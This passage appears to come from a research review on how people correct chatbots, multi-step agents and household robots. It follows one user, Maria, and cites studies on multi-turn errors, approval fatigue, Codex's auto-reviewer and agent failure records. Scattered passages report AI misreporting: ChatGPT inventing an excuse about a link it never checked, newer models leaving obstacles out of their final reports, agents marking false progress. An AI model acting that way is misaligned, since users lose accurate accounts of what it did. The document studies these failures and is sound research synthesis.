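Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's manner but can't supply the knowledge a role requires. Steered answers were also less relevant to the question than prompted ones, averaging 44.0 against about 80, and less coherent, averaging 49.3 against about 88. These averages cover all trials, and quality fell as steering strength rose, so a gentle setting would do less damage. As strength rose, the behaviour usually became stronger up to a point and then weaker. Someone who drags a slider further because the first move was not enough may therefore get less of the behaviour they wanted.

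In Maria's case, a slider could make the chatbot's reply friendlier, but it could not supply a legal limit that the model had never learned. If the model wrongly assumes that she has no garden, she can also write that she has one. Five TalkTuner participants said they preferred the dashboard to typing such details, but no participant was asked to make the same correction both ways. Sliders look most useful for matters of degree, such as warmth or formality, and for preferences that the user can recognise but not describe. Some of these uses may not require changing the model's activations, since a slider can also rewrite the prompt.

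### Who can use these tools, and who wants to

These tools need access to a model's activations, so the researchers who tested them with users worked with downloadable models of 3 to 13 billion weights. Bo and colleagues note that they could not use larger commercial models. A company could add such controls to its own chatbot, but users would have to rely on the company's choice of labels, and people outside the company could not easily check whether a slider's effect matched its label.

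Some people also dislike seeing what a model assumes about them. Five TalkTuner participants called it uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of the guesses for targeted advertising. One said a poor user might find it unpleasant to mark their own status as low. A participant in the study by Bo and colleagues said that seeing an inferred preference displayed "felt judgy".

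Hiding the display does not stop a model from making guesses about its users. *DAIQ* (2025) reports that models infer demographic traits from the wording of questions alone, and warns that other software could store these guesses as profiles that users can't inspect, correct or opt out of. One TalkTuner participant said that if the model was always going to make guesses about her, she would rather see and adjust them. A product could show the guesses only on request, to spare people who don't want to see them. But eight of the 19 participants were surprised by the model's guesses about them, and people who don't know the guesses exist are unlikely to ask.

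## Correcting a chatbot in words

Maria's chatbot has no such sliders, so she has to correct the 55 gallons by typing. She writes, "No, that's wrong. The limit is 110 gallons." Her message adds text to the context but doesn't change the model's weights, so the correction can work only while it stays in the context. Even then, other text in the context can outweigh it.

### One correction in three places

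In the same chat, the model will probably apologise and repeat 110. If Maria then asks how long her barrels would last in a dry month, it will probably use 110 in its calculation. But "55 gallons" is still in the context, and the model may use that figure again many messages later.

A new chat includes neither the wrong answer nor the correction, unless the product draws on past chats. If the error came from a shop's web page, a new search may find that page again, and the user will then have to repeat the correction.

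To avoid this, Maria could save an instruction such as "The rain barrel limit is 110 gallons." The software then adds it to the context of later chats, including those where it doesn't apply. When she asks about her sister's house in another state, the model may give the 110-gallon limit for that state too. The note also won't update if Colorado changes its law. A safer note would name the state, the law and the date she checked it.

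Users can find and change such notes on an assistant's memory page. These pages work best for notes the user wrote, because they can show the exact text. Memories the software created are harder to correct, because editing ChatGPT's summary may leave the old fact in a past chat. Maria can check whether an edit worked by asking a related question in several new chats. Asking the chatbot what it remembers is a weaker test, because it may list the new fact and still use the old one.

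### Early mistakes stay in the context

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models do when they receive a request in pieces. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as arithmetic, programming and database queries, into short messages. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A model that answers before it receives the message about melting will answer three hours, and that answer stays in the context when the missing fact arrives.

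In one experiment, researchers split each instruction into pieces, and a language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the complete instruction at once. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 out of 100 on arithmetic and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Splitting the text did little harm in itself, since the models kept about 95% of their original scores when one message listed all the pieces.

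The researchers ran each conversation ten times and calculated two measures from the scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude measures how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability measures the gap between its best and worst runs. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% but raised unreliability by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but their success varied much more from run to run. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then relying on their own earlier answers.

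They also tested whether repeating the information helps. The table shows GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the information | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message repeating everything | 76.6 |

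For someone whose chat has gone wrong, the most useful comparison is between the second and last rows. In both, the model receives all the information in a single message, but in the last row it also reads the earlier conversation, and it scores 14 points lower. The researchers therefore recommend starting a new chat with everything in one message. Users can ask the old chat to consolidate what they have told it, but they should remove any assumptions the model has added before they paste the result into the new chat.

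These users were simulated and always supplied all the necessary information by the end. Real users may leave something out, but they may also object sooner when an answer looks wrong.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points when the instruction arrived in pieces, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok scored highest with complete instructions but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna, so a model's score on a single question is a poor guide to its performance in a long chat.

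To measure how much a model's own replies contribute, the researchers replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) into successes and made 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) fail. The overall success rate rose from 69% to 75%. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, but in a check on 40 conversations with one small model, replacing the earlier replies raised scores by 36 points more than regenerating the final answer with those replies left in.

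The effect varied greatly by task. Blanking the replies helped most when the model had to choose software commands, but it made programming results worse, perhaps because the earlier code was useful. The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had lowered the score. At least one replacement raised the score in 64% of these conversations. But most replacements changed nothing, some made the result worse, and it hardly mattered how recent the reply was. A user would struggle to guess which reply to remove, so a fresh start is more practical.

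### Corrections that current models follow

Adding a missing detail, changing a detail and changing the whole task make different demands on a model. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested all three with simulated users. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change the location to Brooklyn, then ask the model to make a reservation. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT 5.5 completed correctly.

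| What the user did | Mathematics | Database queries | Document search | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave everything at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Added details later, twice | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Changed details, twice | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Changed the task, twice | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Made all six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Of these, changing a detail is the most like an ordinary correction, and it lowered GPT 5.5's scores by at most 4 points. The apparent gain in fixing software is only two tasks out of 50. Current models therefore seem to follow a clear correction well when little else changes. They have more difficulty when the user also moves on to a different task and they have to work out which earlier details still apply. For database queries, restating the full current request in every message raised the score after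 two changes of task from 65% to 75%, still below the original 80%.

These tests are easier than Maria's case in one respect. The simulated users were changing their own wishes, so they couldn't be mistaken. Maria is disputing a fact, and the context may contain a web page that contradicts her.

Scores also fall in real conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, though some of the drop may be because the follow-ups were harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that retrieving documents for the model improved its answers, but that every retrieval method still did worse when the question was given in pieces.

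Developers may be able to fix much of this. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models fail because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide some support for this in *Found in Conversation*. They trained small models to answer a request spread over several messages as they would if it came in one message, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores.

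### A fix that breaks something else

A successful correction can still break something else. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, over eight rounds of requests about the same program. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it. Requests to handle errors or accept more kinds of input caused most of these losses.

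These models are older than the best current ones, so the rates are probably lower now. The problem is still easy to miss, because users check what they just asked for. Non-experts who change a prompt until one fault disappears seldom go back to the cases that used to work. Retesting three or four of those cases after each change would catch some of the new faults.

### When the user is mistaken

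If Maria is wrong and the chatbot is right, the chatbot may still give way, probably in part because developers reward replies that people prefer, and people often like agreement. Laban and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment, *Are You Sure?*, which found that models performed worse when their answers were challenged. Hint tests also show that models can give way to a user's opinion, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary chats.

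A chatbot that always gives way when a user objects can end up less accurate. Suppose it gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and the user objects to 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. The chatbot fixes 8 answers and spoils 9, so it ends with 89 right. A more accurate chatbot has more right answers that a user could mistakenly object to.

A chatbot that never changed its answer would be no better, because it would ignore the eight good corrections. Ideally the model would change its answer only when the user's message gives it a reason to. Maria can help by pasting in the state's own page. If she has no such evidence, she could ask in a new chat what the limit is and which law sets it, without mentioning either figure.

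### How people object in real chats

Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis, studied 24 conversations in which people noticed a chatbot's factual error and pursued it over several messages. They come from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Erdal describes four ways in which users responded:

- They stated what they knew to be true.
- They tested the chatbot with a question they could already answer.
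- They suggested a cause, for example by asking whether it had made the answer up.
- They complained.

The first response is the most likely to fix the error because it puts new information into the context. A test question may show that the chatbot is weak on a subject, but it does not correct the original answer. If the user asks what caused the error, the model may invent an explanation. A bare complaint contains nothing the model can use.

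The title comes from a user who wanted the support page for a laptop. After several wrong links, the user asked for one from the manufacturer's Japanese website and got another wrong link. When the user complained, ChatGPT apologised and suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had not checked any link. When a user treats the chatbot as responsible for an error, the model produces the kind of account a responsible person would give, which Erdal calls "performative accountability". An apology therefore does not indicate that the next answer will be better.

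Erdal searched for chats containing complaints or repeated apologies, so the thesis can't show how common each response is. Most users may not respond to a failure, since Potts and Sudhof found that most failures in ChatGPT conversations drew no visible reaction from the user.

### Naming the type of error

Users can show a model what to change by naming the mistake, as in "You gave the size of one barrel, and I asked for the legal limit per household," instead of just saying "That's wrong." *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, April 2026) tested something similar on business questions, such as how halving complaints would affect customer losses.

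GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each translated 405 questions into short specifications. Each specification lists what to analyse, which data to include, what to change and what goal to pursue, and a program turns it into a screen of charts and controls. Of the 1,215 specifications, 578 were faulty. Of these, 58 failed to run and 520 produced a working screen that answered the wrong question. For example, one user question was about the most important factors, but the specification contained −5 instead of 5, so the screen listed the least important ones.

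The researchers sorted the faults into nine categories and sent each faulty specification back to the model that had written it. The repair prompt contained the name of the error, a one-sentence description, an explanation of how to fix it and two or three corrected examples. Faulty specifications fell from 578 to 238, and the share of correct ones rose from 52.4% to 80.4%.

Three kinds of misunderstanding about the requested analysis disappeared and one new kind appeared, while seven new kinds of mistake appeared about which data to include. A tenth category of error also emerged, in which the model replaced one part of the specification with another while fixing something else. These figures count kinds of mistake, not how often each occurred. The researchers suggest letting the model change only the faulty part instead of rewriting the whole specification.

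Every faulty specification got the full repair prompt, so the test can't separate the benefit of naming the error from the benefit of the examples or a second attempt. The researchers also knew the right answers and repaired only faulty specifications, whereas an ordinary user might try to "repair" a correct one. Users could not rely on the models for the diagnosis, because the models correctly judged whether a specification contained an error only 64% of the time, when always answering "no error" would have been right about 56% of the time, and they were poor at naming the type of error. Gathani and colleagues did not test whether end users could read the specifications and find the faults.

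### Clearer error messages

Clearer error messages might help people find faults themselves. *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this in an August 2026 experiment on 103 people with experience of Python, a programming language. Each person had three attempts to repair a short faulty program. They saw either Python's standard error message, a brief rewrite that suggested what to do, or a longer rewrite that explained the likely cause. A small Llama model wrote both rewrites.

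| Message | Less skilled people who fixed the program | More skilled people who fixed the program | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46% | 68% | 60% |
| Brief rewrite | 54% | 82% | 71% |
| Longer rewrite | 42% | 90% | 73% |

Participants found the brief rewrite easier to read and less mentally demanding than the standard message, but the differences in repairs were not statistically significant. With about 35 people per message, the experiment would usually miss a real improvement of 11 points, so it leaves open whether the rewrites help.

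The rewrites may help most when the original message misleads. For one program, Python's message pointed to the wrong line. Among the more skilled participants, 2 of 6 fixed the program with the standard message, 5 of 6 with the brief rewrite and 4 of 5 with the longer one. The less skilled participants gained nothing overall from the longer rewrite. Moraru and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have made more work for these participants, and that future tools should respond to what a person has already tried.

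### Changing one part of a prompt

A user who rewrites a whole prompt cannot easily tell which change made the difference. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) presents Malleable Prompting, a writing tool that turns individual phrases in a prompt into controls. In "Write a funny blog post for beginners", the user can turn "funny" into a slider and "beginners" into a menu of audiences. The tool keeps every version in a diagram, so the user can compare two drafts and return to an earlier prompt.

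Menus and number controls replace words in the prompt. Sliders and on/off switches leave the prompt's wording alone and change the probabilities of the next word:

log *p*<sub>new</sub> = log *p*<sub>without</sub> + *λ* × (log *p*<sub>with</sub> − log *p*<sub>without</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>with</sub> is a word's probability when the prompt includes "funny", *p*<sub>without</sub> is its probability when the prompt doesn't, and *λ* is the slider's position, from 0 to 3. Suppose adding "funny" raises the probability of "giggled" from 1% to 4%, a factor of four. At *λ* = 2 the tool applies that factor twice, which gives 16%, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. DimSteer's sliders change activations instead. Both methods need access that ordinary chat products don't give.

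Twelve people tried to reproduce target texts, each defined by four features such as tone and format, using the controls in Malleable Prompting and a plain chat. All used chatbots for writing every day and considered themselves fairly experienced at prompting. They matched an average of 3.61 of the four features with the controls and 3.31 with the chat, a small but statistically significant difference. Their ratings of the two tools differed much more. They rated the ease of comparing versions 6.58 out of 7 with the controls and 3.08 with the chat.

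The controls helped most with matters of degree. One participant had asked the plain chat for a text half as long and got one a fifth as long. Eight of the 12 participants still preferred typing for simple, well-defined tasks. Both versions used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the controls' advantage might shrink with a model that follows written instructions more closely.

The tool also highlights words that a slider has made more or less likely. When the researchers moved the slider, the highlighted words changed in the expected direction 81% of the time, compared with 67% for other words. The highlights are therefore a useful but unreliable guide to what a slider does.

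In DirectGPT, an earlier tool, users act on the output instead of the prompt. *From Words to Widgets* proposes combining the two approaches, and two participants asked for a similar feature that would let them select a passage and have the tool suggest which control would change it. That would suit people who can see what is wrong with a draft but don't know which part of the prompt caused it.

### Prompts that other people have fixed

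Users can also start from a prompt that someone else has corrected. *WORDFLOW* (Wang, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2024) presents a text editor with a public library of prompts. The user selects a passage and presses a button to run a prompt on it. The editor highlights each change for the user to accept or reject.

In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a manager named Ember uses a shared prompt to translate "break the ice" into Japanese and gets a phrase about destroying ice. She adds a sentence explaining that her text is for corporate communications, gets a better translation and shares the new prompt. Her fix could be too broad, because someone who uses the new prompt to write to a friend may get stiff business language.

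Wang and colleagues planned to study how people used the editor but reported no user study, so it is unknown whether shared prompts help non-experts get better results. The library sorts prompts by date or by how often people have run them, and neither shows how often a prompt works.

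## Following and correcting agents that act in many steps

An agent may act on a wrong figure before Maria reads it, whereas a chatbot's wrong figure has no effect until she uses it. Suppose she asks an agent to buy rain barrels up to the legal limit and find someone to install them. It takes a wrong limit of 55 gallons from the shop's page, orders one barrel, cancels another she had ordered earlier and emails an installer. If she then tells it that the limit is 110 gallons, it can use the right figure from then on, but her message doesn't reverse the order, the cancellation or the email.

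### Long tasks and long records

Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that a small early error, such as misreading an ambiguous request, can carry through the later steps and produce a confident wrong result. The risk grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, that is 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Real agents do better because they often notice that a step has failed and make a new plan, but some mistakes, such as ordering one barrel instead of two, don't cause any step to visibly fail.

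The record of a task with many steps is hard to read. Many agents are groups of agents, in which an orchestrator plans the work and instructs others that browse the web, read files or write code. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *DiLLS* records that often run to hundreds of messages. All eight developers they interviewed found it mentally demanding to work out from such records what the agents had done.

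Even specialists disagree about where a task went wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 failed runs in which earlier researchers had marked the decisive error, and found 14 of those marks doubtful. In one run, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem, so both agents were at fault. GPT-5 picked out the marked step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

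### What people can control in Dots and Muse

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working between chats, using their own computer and the apps a user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on December 2, 2026 that ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide could use them. In one example, a dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users can choose what the dot may do on its own, review its work, redirect it and pause it at any time. Pausing prevents further steps but does not undo completed ones.

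One approval can cover many actions. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a user approves each sign-in with a saved password, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI offers some personal accounts an "Always allow" option, which stops repeated approval requests for supported actions, except those that need an extra safety review.

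Purchases have a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that requires a security check for every purchase and is initially available to Pro subscribers in the US. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Users can still dispute eligible purchases under existing card protections, but this is slower and less certain than using an undo button.

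Meta's Muse can connect to a person's email, calendar, car and home. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Sheasha also describes the Sentinel, a separate program that checks every interaction with the outside world and that the agent cannot override. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check on dots before they act. Such checks can limit serious damage, but they would probably let Maria's order through, because buying one barrel is not dangerous.

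Maria herself might have several chances to catch the mistake. The table shows what each could look like in her case.

| Chance to step in | What Maria might see | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Which colour would you like?" | No, because her request left out nothing about the limit |
| Plan | "Find the legal limit, buy barrels up to it, email an installer" | No, because the plan is sound |
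| Approval | "Buy one 55-gallon barrel?" | Only if she wonders why there is just one |
| Summary of actions | "Found a limit of 55 gallons on a shop's website" | Yes, if she reads it and distrusts the source |
| Undo | A button to cancel the order | It reverses the purchase but doesn't reveal the error |

### Clarifying questions

An agent should ask a question when the request is unclear, but not merely because the task is hard. At each step, Matsnev has the model report its confidence that the next action will help and its estimate, from 0 to 1, of how incomplete the request is. If the incompleteness estimate reaches a set threshold, the agent asks the user. With "find me a shirt", it would ask about size and colour. With a precise request and many similar shirts, it might be unsure which to choose but would carry on without asking.

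Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the tasks where the agent asked that really were incomplete) with recall (the share of incomplete tasks where it asked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the household tasks, the average F1 across five models was 73% higher than with a method that uses a single confidence number, and 36% higher than with a version that also keeps earlier confidence numbers. These relative gains don't show how good the questions were in absolute terms. An agent that asked every time would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67, but it would annoy its users. The threshold therefore has to balance needless questions against wrong guesses.

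The model also produces both numbers itself, and models tend to be overconfident. In Maria's case, judging the request complete would have been correct. The fault was in the web page, and asking her what she wanted would not have uncovered it.

### Editing the plan

A plan is much shorter than a record of hundreds of messages, and the user can correct it before the agent acts. If the plan included "buy one barrel", Maria could change it to "buy barrels up to the limit on the state's website". OpenAI offers a looser form of this in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. Users can follow its progress, answer its questions and change its direction.

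But an agent may not follow the plan. Sheng and colleagues had developers examine failed runs, including some in which the agent had skipped an action in the plan. One experienced participant had never realised that this could happen. Ma and colleagues found that agents also frequently failed to carry out edited instructions. The researchers told a browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, where the link it needed was, but the agent had no command for this and scrolled down a single page. Editing the plan could not fix that, although the researchers later solved the task by adding the command. A user who edits a plan therefore needs to be able to see whether the agent carried out the edit.

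### Approving by habit

When an agent asks for approval before every action, people stop reading the requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can work freely inside a restricted area of the computer but by default needs approval for actions outside it. Some users approved commands they didn't fully understand because they were tired or lacked expertise, though the researchers don't report how many. Others turned the restrictions off. Within OpenAI, a sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets Codex do almost anything a program can do.

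OpenAI now offers a second model that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its restricted area, so the user doesn't have to. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within the company, 720 needed this review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and asked the user about the other 3, so the user would see 3 requests instead of 720.

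These numbers also help explain why people approve requests without reading them. Someone who approved all 720 requests unread would have agreed with the reviewer on all but 7, or 99% of the time. A person reading their 400th request of the week is unlikely to catch those 7.

The reviewer also makes mistakes. In artificial test cases, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and let about one in ten through. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, which shows that it seldom blocks actions users would approve. This result doesn't show that the reviewer is safe, because some of those users may have approved by habit.

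This evidence comes from a coding agent. People may read a request to spend $120 more carefully than a request to run a command, and a purchase is easier to understand. But Maria would still have to notice what was missing from a request that looked normal. If the request included the reason, such as "One barrel, because the limit is 55 gallons", she would have something to check.

### Summaries of what the agent did

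A summary can direct a reader to the part of the record that matters. DiLLS, a program built by Sheng and colleagues, organises a record in three layers. The top layer shows each plan and marks its actions as completed, failed or not started. Clicking one of these marks opens a list of the individual steps, and clicking a step opens the original messages.

Twelve developers who had built multi-agent systems before used DiLLS to examine one failed task and a plain chronological record to examine another, with 20 minutes for each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the plain record. They rated their confidence in their findings at 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS, compared with 3.42 with the plain record.

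The researchers had no list of correct answers, so some of the extra failures may have been false alarms. With DiLLS, all three people who examined the same task agreed on 58% of the reported failures, compared with 20% with the plain record. This could mean that they were right more often, or that the summary led them all to look in the same places.

DiLLS relies partly on the agents' own assessment of their progress, which can be wrong. One participant compared two plans, checked the details and discovered that the agents had marked a step as progress although they had only found a web address they already had.

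Sheng and colleagues designed DiLLS with and for developers, so its benefit to non-experts is untested. Maria would probably need less detail and plainer language. The participants also knew that each task had failed, whereas Maria would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

### Changing one step and running the rest again

Software can also look for the fault by testing possible causes. DoVer, the method developed by Ma and colleagues, works as follows:

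1. A language model divides the record into attempts, each beginning with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it guesses which step caused the failure.
3. It rewrites the plan or the instruction at that step.
4. The agents keep everything before that step and run the rest again, three times.

If at least two of the three runs succeed, DoVer counts the guess as confirmed. If the agents follow the new instruction without getting much further, it rejects the guess. In one case, DoVer guessed that a browsing agent had failed to open a data file about train passengers. The agent followed the instruction to open the file, but the task still failed because the agent had already opened it in the original run.

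The researchers tested DoVer on Magentic-One, a Microsoft system of several agents, using questions that require web searches and files.

| Questions | Changes tested | New runs that succeeded | Guesses confirmed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 28.6% |

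The paper states that DoVer recovers 18% to 28% of failures, but these percentages are shares of new runs, not of failed tasks, and most tasks had several repair attempts. On mathematics problems with a different set of agents, 49% of new runs succeeded. The agents used GPT-4o, so newer models might follow the edited instructions more reliably.

Ma and colleagues also tried two methods in which the agent tried again after its final answer was criticised. Neither solved any of the 26 failed tasks in the mixed GAIA set. Telling an agent to check its work at the end may therefore achieve less than correcting the step where it went wrong.

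*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps of a single agent more systematically. For each step, a model proposes three small corrections. The step's causal responsibility score is 1 if at least one correction turns the failed run into a success and 0 otherwise. CausalFlow found a repair for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The table compares CausalFlow with Self-Refine, a simpler method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer.

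| Task | CausalFlow repaired | Self-Refine repaired | Check on CausalFlow's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 52.4% | 2.9% | A prediction of the outcome |
| Programming | 41.2% | 80.3% | Running the program |
| Difficult web questions | 21.9% | 16.7% | A prediction of the outcome |
| Medical web searches | 44.5% | 3.8% | A prediction of the outcome |

CausalFlow reran the remaining steps to check only its 201 programming repairs. For the other 354, it predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. Self-Refine did much better on the programming tasks, though with larger changes. CausalFlow also needs the agent to write its steps in a fixed format, which lowered the agent's initial accuracy in arithmetic from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs only restored it to 88.1%.

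A successful change also doesn't prove that the original step was at fault. With ten steps and three corrections for each, CausalFlow has 30 chances to succeed. If each had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would do so 45% of the time. DoVer's rule that two of three runs must succeed protects better against this.

Researchers tested both methods on tasks with known answers, so they could tell when a repair had worked. Maria has no known answer to check her barrels against, and running her task again could place a second order and send another email. Saved checkpoints restore the agent's messages and browsing history but cannot recall an email that has reached the installer. Developers could run such tests in a simulated shop and show users only the likely cause, but neither study tested whether a non-expert could use the result.

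### Can users trust the final report?

Most users will read only the agent's final message, and a newer model can write a less complete one even if it behaves better during the task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

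OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Maria could try something similar by asking her agent to list anything it could not open, any step it skipped and each figure it relied on, with its source. The Codex result suggests this might help, but other agents may respond differently.

An omission in an agent's report is easy to overlook, like a missing step in an explanation. For example, if an agent could not open the state's website and checked the legal limit on the shop's page instead, the report "I ordered a barrel within the legal limit" would still sound complete.

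For actions outside the chat, Maria can compare the report with records the agent did not write. The shop's confirmation shows how many barrels it ordered, her sent mail shows what it told the installer, and her card statement shows what she paid. She can't learn from these records why the agent chose one barrel, so she would still have to look up the limit herself.

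## How robots explain their failures to the people around them

Suppose Maria asks a household robot to take the milk from the dining table to the kitchen counter. The robot drives to the table, raises its arm and stops. She can see that something went wrong, but not why. The carton may be hidden behind a cereal box, out of reach, or too close to other objects for the gripper to fit. The robot's software may also have failed. She could fix most of these problems herself if she knew which one had occurred.

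### A readable plan or a stream of numbers

In one design, a language model plans the task and other software carries it out. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) gives SayCan as an early example. The robot has a list of learned skills, such as picking up an object. The language model suggests what to do next, and the system chooses the most suitable skill from the list. This produces a plan in words, such as "go to the table, find the milk, pick it up". If the robot stops, the software can report which step failed. But the plan doesn't show what happened during a step, so it may not show why the robot failed to pick up the milk.

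In the other design, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that writes codes such as "a20 a25", each standing for a distance along one axis. A reader can't tell from these codes what the robot is trying to do. Some newer models, called reasoning models, write a short plan in words before they move, but the plain ones leave no such text.

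Movement also doesn't show that such a robot has understood a request. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports tests in which researchers kept the scene the same and changed only the instruction. Robots started moving even when the instruction was missing or meaningless. With two versions of GR00T, a robot model from NVIDIA, the instruction determined which task the robot did but not whether it started, and the robot moved even when the task was impossible. If Maria asked for milk when there was none, such a robot might reach for something anyway instead of telling her.

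### What people need to be told

Later systems build on an experiment by Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*. They simulated a robot that carried objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and staged failures with six causes. They wanted non-experts, so of the 80 people they recruited online, they excluded 10 who diagnosed every failure correctly without help. The other 70 diagnosed six failures unaided, then twelve more with one of the following kinds of explanation.

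| What the explanation contained | Example for a hidden object |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| The failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| The failed action and its cause | The robot could not find the object because something is hiding it |
| The last successful action and the failed one | The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object |
| All three | The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object because something is hiding it |

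People improved most at naming the fault when the explanation included the cause. They did significantly better than people who got no explanation or learned only which actions had succeeded or failed. People who were told both the cause and the last successful action scored highest on average, and this fuller explanation was especially useful for faults inside the robot, which nobody could see in the pictures. But each group had only 13 to 15 people, too few to establish that adding the last successful action helped.

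The explanations helped people less with choosing a remedy than with identifying the fault. People who read the cause did better than those who read nothing, but the paper reports no significant advantage over people who knew only which action had failed. Choosing a remedy is the more important test, because anyone who reads "something is hiding it" has already been told the fault. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and knew the cause of every failure, so the experiment measured how much correct explanations help but did not test whether a robot could produce them.

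To find out, Das and colleagues trained a small neural network to write the full version from the robot's data. In an office absent from its training data, the text was exactly right 82% of the time. The network had trouble distinguishing an object that was too far away from one that was too close to others, although the two need different remedies. In a second experiment, with 41 people, the generated explanations helped people name the fault, but the improvement in choosing a remedy narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). The researchers conclude that the generated explanations worked as well as their own. The groups were too small to establish that, and the researchers had chosen the best of ten trained networks by its score on the same office scenes that participants saw.

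### REFLECT: from sensor data to a correction plan

That network had learned only six causes. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, used GPT-4 to explain a much wider range of failures. Their program works as follows:

1. **Sensor data.** The robot records colour and depth images, sound, and the state of its own parts.
2. **Layered summary.** The bottom layer lists the objects, their states and positions, and any sounds. The middle layer keeps only the moments when something changed and describes them in text. The top layer keeps only the end of each step in the plan.
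3. **Question to the language model.** For each step, the program asks GPT-4 whether the robot achieved its goal. If it did not, GPT-4 gets the middle layer up to that moment. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, GPT-4 gets the plan and the final scene.
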